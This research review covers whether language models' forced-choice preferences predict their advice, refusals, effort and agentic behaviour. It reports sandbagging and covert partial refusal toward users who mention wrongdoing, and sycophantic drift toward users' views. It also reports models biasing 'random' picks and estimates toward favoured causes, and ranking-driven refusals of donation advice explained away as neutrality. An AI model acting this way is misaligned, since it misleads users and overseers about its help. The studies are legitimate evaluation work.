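In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether a model's ranking of organisations predicts how it advises and helps people. They used five leading models, which they don't name, and 72 organisations of one undisclosed kind. Each model had to pick the organisation with "the most positive impact on the world" from each of the 2,556 possible pairs. The researchers asked about each pair five times, alternating the order of the two organisations.

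They turned the answers into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every organisation starts a round at 1,500 points and gains or loses 32 points for each win above or below the expected number. An organisation that wins 50 of its 71 comparisons gains 32 × (50 − 35.5) = 464 points. All organisations start equal and the ratings change only once per round, so the final ratings rank them by win rate. A Bradley–Terry fit would produce the same order, since every pair comes up equally often.

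As a check, the models also ranked 36 of the organisations by impact in a single list. These lists had rank correlations of 0.91 or 0.92 with the pairwise rankings. When the models sorted the same organisations alphabetically, the two methods agreed almost perfectly. The small disagreements about impact therefore come from the models' judgments, not from difficulty in sorting a list.

Slama and colleagues then simulated a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two organisations to donate to. In another version, the user had won $100,000 and asked how to divide it. The table shows how well the impact rankings matched these answers and two other kinds of behaviour. A positive correlation means the behaviour favoured the higher-ranked organisations.

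| Behaviour | Organisations | Rank correlation, lowest and highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on which of two to donate to | 72 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 | 36 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Willingness to give donation advice | 72 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 72 | −0.24 to 0.64 |

No donation choice influenced the impact rankings, so the first row comes close to a withheld-context test with no calibration choices. However, it compares two complete rankings rather than scoring individual choices. Under the normality assumption used earlier for languages, the impact ranking and the advice would put 89% to 94% of pairs in the same order. For the division of $100,000, the share would be 80% to 87%.

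The questions are also very similar. A sensible adviser would usually recommend the organisation with the more positive impact, and the $100,000 prompt includes an instruction to give more to the "more useful" organisations. The high correlations therefore show that the models judge the same organisations consistently in two situations, which they could do without wanting their favourites funded. This still matters to users, because a model's ranking can affect where their money goes even if nobody told the model to promote particular organisations.

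### Counting refusals

The models often refused to give donation advice, so Slama and colleagues ended their prompts with the opening words of a reply, such as "The organisation I should donate to is". To study the refusals, they left those words out and repeated each question until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times. If it never did, they recorded 101 attempts. An organisation's score is the average number of attempts over all its pairs. In all five models, lower-ranked organisations tended to need more attempts.

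This measure gives a lot of weight to pairs that the model almost always refuses. If a model refuses half the time, it takes two attempts on average to get an answer. At a refusal rate of 90% it takes ten, and at 99% the average is about 64, even with the limit on attempts. A few such pairs can therefore dominate an organisation's average. Model D reached the limit in 37% of cases. For the other four models, the correlation kept its direction when the researchers left out the cases that reached the limit.

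Refusals of particular questions are harder to predict than these averages suggest. Slama and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the number of attempts from the two organisations' ratings and the product of those ratings. It explained 5% to 31% of the variation in attempts, depending on the language model. When both organisations were rated one standard deviation below average, Model D needed about 43 more attempts than for an average pair, while Model A needed about one more.

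The models' explanations rarely reveal this pattern. Model B cited neutrality in 92% of its refusals, and three others mostly replied that the decision was personal. A user who gets such an answer cannot tell that the model would have been more willing to discuss other organisations.

### Accuracy for a good cause

To test effort, Slama and colleagues had the simulated user ask for help with a competition question and promise to donate the $1,000 prize to a named organisation. The questions came from BoolQ, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and answers true or false. They measured accuracy for each organisation on 9,427 questions.

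Models B and C were more accurate for organisations they ranked higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Model D was less accurate for those it ranked higher (−0.24), and the other two models showed no significant relationship. A second set of 3,270 questions gave the same pattern. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect in two of five models as weak evidence.

The effects were also tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred organisations to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Such a small difference can still produce a correlation of 0.64 because averaging over thousands of questions removes most of the noise. The ranking predicts which organisations receive slightly better help, but a user would hardly notice the difference.

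Refusals in this task were inconsistent too. Models A and B never refused. Model C again refused more often for lower-ranked organisations, but Model D refused more often for higher-ranked ones, with a correlation of −0.54. Model D's correlation for donation advice had been 0.66, so a forecast based on its refusals there would have had the wrong sign here.

Slama and colleagues also tried two benchmarks that require multiple steps and tool use. GAIA contains general research questions, and Cybench contains computer security challenges. To limit the cost, they used only each model's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked organisations, and ran each task five times per organisation. This gave 2,650 runs per model on 53 GAIA tasks and 800 on 16 Cybench tasks. They found no significant difference between preferred and dispreferred organisations on either benchmark.

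These tests could have detected only fairly large effects. If a model solves 80% of the tasks and the runs are independent, the GAIA test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 percentage points, and the Cybench test has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. Detecting a difference of 0.7 points, similar to Model C's on BoolQ, would take roughly 51,000 runs for each group of organisations. Comparing runs of the same task would reduce that number, but probably not by enough.

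When the researchers reanalysed the BoolQ results with only the ten extreme organisations, for example, Model C's effect remained significant but Model B's did not. The Cybench tasks had another limitation, because the researchers chose tasks with high solve rates. A model that already solves nearly every task can't do much better for an organisation it prefers, although it could still do worse for one it ranks low.

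### A preferred outcome as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman designed a more sensitive test of effort, using writing tasks where one answer can be better than another without either being wrong. The four tasks were writing persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translating Chinese into English. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if judges chose its text as the best.

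The outcomes came from the model's own fitted rankings. Three domains concerned saving people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth concerned political policies. Many of the withheld pairs behind the 94.4% accuracy reported earlier were probably easy to predict. Within each religion, nationality or species, utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved, so most models would choose to save 1,000 Buddhists over one Christian.

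For the writing test, each model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, one from the top third of the model's ranking and one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes. They reached a verdict on 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs, and the rest were ties.

Texts written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Results for individual tasks ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts, and every interval included 50%.

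### Why the null result is informative

A result near 50% could also mean that the judges can't recognise better writing, that the models can't write any better, or that the models ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check these possibilities. The last column of the table gives the share of measured text features, such as length, vocabulary and depth of argument, that moved in the direction the judges preferred.

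| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate for the first version | 95% interval | Features that moved the preferred way |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% | 53% |
| Instruction to try as hard as possible, instead of none | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% | 88% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% | 66% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% | 41% |

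The effort instruction shows that the models could write better and that the judges noticed. It lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and incident reports by 66, while the promised outcome changed their length by less than two words. The role comparison, in which only the description of the writer's skill differed, shows that a much subtler cue can also have an effect.

The researchers used the same kind of competition prompt for the harmful outcomes, such as research on biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. After refusals were removed, the texts were worse than those the models wrote with no outcome at stake, so the models must have processed the sentence about the outcome, at least when it described something harmful.

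Other checks make a hidden effect less likely. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't reliably increase the win rate, and switching on reasoning for the essays made no difference. High-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons against the prompt that the effort instruction had easily beaten, so the models didn't write better for these outcomes even though they had room to improve.

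A very small effect remains possible. If the quality of the texts follows a bell curve, a win rate of 53.6% corresponds to an improvement of about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 1.0 for the effort instruction. Model C's effect on BoolQ was about 0.02 standard deviations of a single answer. An effect of that size would produce a win rate of about 50.6%, which is well within Zhou and Ackerman's interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

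None of the comparisons shows that a good outcome can improve a model's writing. The effort and role prompts change what the user asks for, and the harmful outcomes make the text worse. Models may respond only to consequences they oppose. In the three domains about saving lives, even the low-ranked outcome is good, so a model has little reason to write badly. The policy domain is different because its lowest-ranked outcomes include a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty.

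Weak evidence for this comes from the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, where the higher-ranked side won 57.3% of comparisons. According to Ackerman, that result comes entirely from policies and seems to reflect worse writing for the policies that models ranked low. But this is only one of ten groups, and the policy domain as a whole showed no significant trend.

### When an unwelcome purpose lowers quality

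Other experiments also suggest that it is easier to make models do worse than better. *Model Organisms of Sandbagging in the Wild* compares models' answers to two versions of 494 medical questions. Both versions ask for the same advice, but in one the user mentions wrongdoing, such as pocketing charity donations. Answers to these users contained fewer points, even after the researchers excluded refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics. The advice the models gave was no less accurate.

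The effects were small and inconsistent, and they appeared only where longer answers tend to earn higher scores. This may help explain why BoolQ showed so little effect, since a true-or-false answer can't leave out details. The researchers found no drop in accuracy on multiple-choice questions and no difference in their small coding experiments.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability. Concern about it motivated the donation study, but Slama and colleagues state that they don't directly measure it. In the shorter medical answers, a model might be partly refusing without saying so instead of sandbagging, although the results were similar for models that other developers had modified not to refuse.

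*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Zhou and Ackerman. In the study, five models rated their motivation for many different tasks from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated positively with the quality of the models' work, as judged by a language model (0.33 to 0.41). When the models had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out, they also tended to choose the one they had rated higher.

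In an online discussion of his results, Ackerman replied that these ratings may be predictions of performance. A model might give a low rating to counting to one billion because it can't finish the task. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the outcome, which rules out this explanation.

In one experiment, Nahum and colleagues also kept the task fixed and added a sentence meant to change the model's motivation. Sentences meant to increase it, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the work. Describing the task as meaningless reduced both effort and quality. These results agree with Zhou and Ackerman's, although a model could also take that description as permission to do less.

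### Decisions and quality of work

Rankings predict behaviour best when the new task requires the model to rank the same items again, as donation advice explicitly does. They predict it less well when the preference would have to change how well the model reads, writes or solves problems. An experiment on random choices suggests that a preference can affect a decision even when the user asks the model to ignore the preference.

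In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Giving it a tool that returns the current time reduced the correlation to 0.53, and a tool that flips a coin reduced it to 0.14.

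The time tool helped less because a model could look at the time first and then decide which digits favoured which activity, as Claude Opus 4.7 did to choose a mountain hike over a nightclub. A coin leaves the model less freedom because there is an obvious rule for using it. The ratings were highly correlated with the models' ratings of what is good for the friends, so they may partly reflect that judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

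A model's preferences can also influence its answer when that answer directly determines an outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that would fund the good cause. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that the user had in effect told the model which answer to give. Treutlein replied that the prompt also asks for the most accurate estimate, and that Claude models showed less bias when the estimate decided only who would choose the charity.

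The best evidence that preferences affect effort comes from an exploratory experiment in the same paper. Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, then counted how many times each model tried before stopping. The number of attempts correlated with the model's own ratings of how much it liked each recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

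There were only about 16 recipients, so the 95% intervals are wide. Claude's runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.85, and Gemini's includes zero. Excluding refusals also left little data for some recipients. For example, GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Trump campaign in 47 of 50 runs. A model might also give up sooner on a controversial recipient out of caution about whether the payment is appropriate, rather than from a lack of motivation.

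Even if the effect is real, trying again differs from writing a better essay. The model decides after each failure whether to continue, and a slight preference can influence each decision. Writing an essay involves no such obvious point at which to act on the promised outcome. This could explain why ratings predicted persistence while utilities did not predict quality, but the studies also used different models and different measures of preference. A direct test would use the same model and the same fitted utilities for both tasks.

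### Why preferences might not affect effort

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences. A model trained to do good work for every user would give similar help whichever organisation benefits. If so, preferences could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker helpfulness training.

Zhou and Ackerman's results limit this explanation, because the models improved when told to try harder and so can't have been doing their best already. Training may instead have taught them to adjust their effort to the user's instructions and ignore what happens afterwards, unless it is harmful. Ackerman agreed in the discussion that testing models without assistant training would be interesting, but saw no reason to expect them to act more on their preferences.

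On some benchmarks, the models may already be trying as hard as they can. Before choosing the writing tasks, the researchers strongly instructed the models to make an effort on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks, and scores didn't improve. The same may be true of GAIA and Cybench. If a direct instruction has no effect there, a null result for preferred organisations is weak evidence about motivation.

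The models may also doubt that anyone will fund the promised outcome, since it is hard to believe that a sponsor would save 1,000 lives because of an essay. Ackerman argued that this doubt doesn't explain the null result, because harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and the models' reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a model may avoid helping a biological weapons project even if it considers the project fictional. The second is more direct evidence, although most of the experiments ran without reasoning. Ackerman also accepted that tests on stronger models would need more careful prompts. One commenter proposed a more believable version, in which a student needs help to pass a class that leads to a career in saving pandas. The stakes would be more realistic, but also smaller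 and less certain.

The rankings may instead reflect associations from the training data rather than goals. Slama and colleagues consider this likely for their own results. A model may have learned that one organisation has a better reputation than another and use that knowledge whenever a question calls for a comparison. This would explain why advice was predicted accurately and why there was no effect on writing. It fits the persistence results less well, if those results hold up.

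Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences a model shows in forced choices aren't desires that motivate it, so preferences that look misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports the first point for the tasks and models they tested, which didn't include the strongest models available. The second point is easy to read too broadly, because a preference can do harm without motivating the model. A model that values lives differently by nationality could give biased advice on which aid programme to fund, even if it would write an equally good grant proposal for each programme.

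## From single choices to conversations and agentic tasks

When a model recommends a charity or writes an essay, it answers once. In a long conversation or an agentic task, where it uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, each action becomes part of the context for the next one. If the model starts by searching the web, its next choice depends on what the search returns, so a researcher has to predict the contexts as well as the choices. The model also has no fixed list of options, and at most steps it could run any command or write any message.

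### How errors build up over many steps

If a predictor gets each step right with 95% probability and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of predicting twenty steps in a row correctly (0.95 to the power of 20). Real errors aren't independent, partly because one decision can change all the steps that follow. *PSE* (2026) replaced parts of a tool-using agent with other models and identified planning as the main bottleneck. A bad decision about whether to look for another tool, use one or stop changed the agent's later tool choices and observations, even when a stronger model made those choices. Similarly, a predictor that wrongly expects the agent to search for another tool at step three will base its later predictions on a search that didn't happen.

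Errors can also cluster in certain runs. Suppose a predictor gets every step right in half the runs and 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but it predicts all twenty steps correctly in 56% of runs.

The result also depends on how researchers score the predictions. In stepwise scoring, the predictor sees everything that happened before each step, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. In whole-run scoring, it has to simulate the run from the beginning, as it would if someone wanted a prediction before deploying an agent. Requiring all twenty steps to match is usually too strict, because an agent that reads two files in the opposite order may still reach the same outcome. It therefore makes sense to score the predicted outcome as well.

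A model's next step may be hard to predict even if a researcher knows what the model wants to achieve. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) looked at points where an agent could continue with different tools. At 49% of them, the tool the model ranked higher led to success less often than an alternative. Even if the model wanted the task to succeed, a predictor that assumed it would pick the most effective tool would often be wrong.

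### From one-off questions to short games

The experiments by Abels and colleagues come close to a test of prediction over several steps. Their games last one to five rounds, and in each round the language model picks a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The core of their choice model is

P(a) ∝ e^(β·Q(a) + b·r(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, including its expected consequences in later rounds, and β measures how closely choices follow those values. The term r(a) is 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise, so a positive b means the language model tends to repeat its previous action. With b = 1 and only two available actions of equal value, it would do so 73% of the time. The full version also allows for random choices and for planning only one round ahead.

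Abels and colleagues estimated the preferences of three language models from their answers to 15 sets of one-off questions, for example about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. They then used these preferences to predict the models' choices in the last round of multi-round games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. Without a persona, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted in every game. Their answers to the one-off questions implied that they gave their partner's payoff roughly as much weight as their own, but their choices in the games implied that they gave it almost none.

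Predictions from one game to another were more successful. For models with personas, they were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model would act optimally on its instructed priorities. That baseline is weak for predicting probabilities because it treats choices as almost certain. The collective-risk game, in which players lose money if their combined contributions are too small, predicted each of the other two games better than those two predicted each other.

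This suggests taking calibration choices from a setting similar to the one being predicted. However, Abels and colleagues used stepwise scoring, with the real history of each game, and told the models the rule their partner would follow, whereas a user or a website is much less predictable.

### Early and late in a conversation

Conversations can change a model's answers even when it has no tools. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 five-turn conversations in which a simulated user discussed a contested claim with one of ten models. In 26.6% of the conversations, the model was neutral or refused to answer in the first turn but agreed with the claim in the fifth. A forecast that the model would repeat its first answer would have been wrong in at least those cases.

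The most common change from one turn to the next was from neutral to agreement (76 cases), followed by neutral to disagreement (63 cases). The models usually moved towards the user's view, so a predictor that knows that view might do much better than one that knows only the model's first answer. The models drifted in more conversations when users asked for their opinion directly (51.0%) than when users asked indirectly (36.3%). Yet they agreed with users more often overall in the indirect conversations, because they conceded in the first turn, which left little room for drift. A model's answer can therefore be stable even though the user has influenced it.

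Values set by an instruction may fade as a conversation continues. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B in 100-turn conversations where only the first turn included an instruction to express strong or reversed benevolence. Both effects gradually weakened towards neutral, the reversed one slightly faster. A factor model could represent this fading as a loading that shrinks with each turn. Estimating how quickly it shrinks would require calibration choices from several points in the conversation.

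A steady decline won't fit every conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that models often expressed a value strongly in the first turn and more mildly later, even without steering. In one condition, four steering methods all moved the conversation towards the value of power over the first three or four turns. By the seventh turn, the conversation had returned to universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) under one method but still favored power under another. An average over the whole conversation would hide these differences.

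Other changes may affect style more than preferences. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a measure of agreement rose from 0.279 in the first three turns to 0.688 in turns 18 to 20, while rebuttals became less common. A model can sound friendlier without choosing different items. To check whether its choices also change, a researcher could save copies of a conversation after one, five and twenty turns and ask the same forced-choice questions in each copy, so that the questions don't affect the rest of the conversation. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar, but with software logs rather than conversations in which another speaker can argue with the model.

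Agents face a related problem because their own past actions fill the context. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) compares the actions an agent takes after seeing its full history with those it takes after seeing only recent events. With the full history, the agent is more likely to repeat its earlier behaviour, so the researchers train it to favour the actions based on the shorter history. How much history the software keeps could therefore change a model's choices, which matters when predicting them.

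### The same values in chat and in tool use

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, using 4,335 tasks in simulated environments. Each task is designed so that an agent can complete it in different ways depending on which of two values it favours, but the task description doesn't mention the conflict. A language model scores the agent's whole sequence of actions for both values, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into a ranking.

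For four models, they also converted the tasks into multiple-choice questions that described the possible courses of action. They published the rankings from both formats for five moral values, such as care and loyalty, and for six traits related to a need for certainty, such as decisiveness and a preference for order. The table shows how many pairs of values each model ranked in the same order in both formats, counted from those rankings.

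| Model | Moral values, matching pairs out of 10 | Need for certainty, matching pairs out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 10 |

Overall, the multiple-choice rankings put 61 of the 100 pairs in the right order, compared with about 50 for guessing. Another model's ranking as an agent would have done almost as well, getting 59% right on average. In one mismatch between the two settings, GPT-5.4 ranked fairness fourth of the five moral values in multiple choice but first as an agent.

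These numbers are small, and some of the mismatch could be noise in the rankings or in the judge's scores. The two formats also differ in that multiple choice shows the model the alternatives, while an agent may not think of them all. Even so, the result is a reason not to use multiple-choice answers to predict which values an agent will favour.

The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, also affected the scores. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses and scored each value from 0 to 10. For 74% of the combinations of model and value, the highest and lowest scores across harnesses differed by more than 1 point, and for 26% by more than 2 points. They overstate the effect when they describe these changes as comparable to the differences between model families, because their figures for model families are averages over many values, which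 naturally vary less than scores for one value. The models also differ widely on single values. In the same basic harness, scores for authority ranged from 2.09 for Gemini 3 Flash to 7.80 for Grok 4.20.

The same harness could have opposite effects on different models. OpenAI's Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. Correcting for a harness's effect using an estimate from one model may therefore make predictions worse for another. Researchers should treat each harness as a separate context and collect calibration choices from the model whose choices they want to predict.

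Value scores can also be too general to predict an agent's particular steps. *AgentHabit* (2026) points out that a high score for openness doesn't indicate whether an agent will explore several approaches or commit to one early. Preferences about who benefits may affect an agent's performance even less. Slama and colleagues, for example, reported null results on GAIA and Cybench.

### Choosing a task and starting work on it

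Wang and colleagues made models start the tasks they picked. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, like sorting words or converting temperatures, than for creative ones, like writing metaphors or crossword clues. The comparison controlled for output length. The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the second correlation could easily be due to chance.

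The second experiment used 200 Quora-style questions: 180 real ones in nine categories and 20 synthetic "leisure" questions based on what models write when they can choose the topic. Each model made 900 choices and answered the questions it picked. Apart from leisure, models preferred explaining concepts and solving technical problems, and they tended to avoid ethical judgments and product recommendations. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user might not want to hear. In a larger set of questions, this feature lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so models would choose it over an otherwise similar question only 14% of the time.

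The third experiment used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, with 20 from each of nine industry sectors. Each model made 720 choices. The researchers stopped the output after 300 tokens without warning the models, so each choice was to start a task rather than finish it. Models generally favoured tasks from professional, scientific and technical services over those from real estate and retail.

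| Preferences compared between models | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 categories of question | 0.79 |
| 200 individual questions | 0.63 |
| 9 sectors of professional work | 0.53 |
| 180 individual professional tasks | 0.46 |

Because models agree closely on question categories, another model's scores are a strong baseline for any prediction. This agreement is partly due to leisure, which almost every model ranked first among only ten categories.

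Agreement on professional tasks may be lower because models have different preferences or because the measurements are noisier. Some models had much stronger position bias on these tasks. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first-listed task by odds of 257 to 1, so its choices provide very little information about the tasks themselves.

The design also limits predictions for individual questions. Wang and colleagues numbered the questions in each category from 1 to 20 and compared each one only with questions that had the same number. No chain of comparisons connects question 3 in one category to question 7 in another, so the relative scores of those two questions depend mostly on a penalty in the fitting procedure. The category scores are better supported because they combine all twenty groups.

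*Social Priors* (2026) has since adapted the method to 60 creative and tedious tasks, showing every pair in both orders. It varies who benefits from the work and lets the model opt out. Fixing the utility of opting out at zero gives the scale a meaningful zero point, which would help predict when an agent will stop working.

Developers also measure task preferences, as Anthropic did in the welfare assessment in its system card (the document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the card, Anthropic offered models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. Ratings of how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was best predicted the models' choices. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and it was the first to show a significant preference for tasks with more autonomy. These preferences might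 help predict which task the model would take on, but not what it would do after starting it.

### Free writing, free sessions and the "leisure" result

Wang and colleagues also asked each model for 20 essays on a topic of its choice, without giving it options. Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled the essays, classed 336 of the 400 as contemplative in tone. Memory was the most common topic, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28.

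They then gave each model 20 sessions of "free time" with a command line, web search and a tool for opening web pages. Each session lasted up to ten turns, unless the model ended it sooner. The models differed much more here. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew fractals or simulated cellular automata, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models got confused by the tools and quit early, so their behaviour partly reflects ability rather than preference. More capable models tended to use more turns (correlation 0.66).

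The essays may seem more alike than the sessions partly because of how they were labeled. "Contemplative" describes a tone and can cover essays on many subjects, whereas the session labels describe activities. A fairer comparison would classify both by subject, or measure how well a coder could guess which model produced each essay and each session.

Wang and colleagues created the leisure questions by having Llama 3.3 70B read the models' free writing and invent a casual question that could have prompted each text. For example, it turned a text about fungi into a question about what makes fungi so special. In the forced choices, nearly every model preferred leisure questions to all nine categories of real questions, often by hundreds of Elo points.

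This is evidence that what models write freely is related to what they choose when given options, but there are other possible explanations. Models might prefer the phrasing of the leisure questions, because a language model wrote those and people wrote the rest. The fungi question also resembles a request to explain a concept, which was already a popular category. One could test this by creating questions in the same way from the models' answers to ordinary requests. If models preferred those questions as strongly, the free writing wouldn't be the reason.

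The result also concerns models in general rather than any particular model. Every model was given the same 20 questions, based on texts from the whole group, so GPT-5.4's choices don't show that it prefers the subjects it writes about. Almost all models share the preference for leisure, so that preference can't explain why one model draws fractals and another reads the news.

### Predicting a model's own sessions

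Wang and colleagues don't report using a model's fitted scores to predict its later sessions. More generally, direct evidence on whether utilities from forced choices predict whole conversations or agentic runs seems to be missing. An extension of their free sessions could provide some:

1. Use the existing sessions to list about 15 activities, such as drawing a fractal, reading astronomy news, writing a story or stopping.
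2. Have each model choose between every pair of activities and start the one it picks. With ten answers in each order, this takes 2,100 choices per model. Fit the utilities and then freeze them.
3. Predict the probability of each activity in new sessions, including a category for anything not on the list. Use a few of these sessions to calibrate the scale of the utilities and the share of unlisted activities.
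4. Run at least 100 further sessions per model and have coders label the activities without knowing which model produced them.
5. Compare the predictions with those from other models' utilities and from the same model's earlier sessions.

The existing 20 sessions per model are too few for the test. If a model draws a fractal in half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 100 sessions.

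Other models' utilities serve the same purpose here as in a test on free-form answers. Earlier sessions provide a further check. If they predict a model's new sessions well but its utilities don't, the model's free behaviour is stable and the forced choices have failed to capture the reasons for it.

The first activity in a session would be the easiest to predict because no earlier actions influence it. For later activities, the researcher could use both stepwise and whole-run scoring. A model that has just drawn one fractal may well draw another, so these predictions should also have to beat a simple rule that assumes the model will continue what it is doing. The ten-turn limit would have to be higher, since stronger models often reached it before they chose to stop. Running some sessions in a second harness would show whether the predictions depend on the software.
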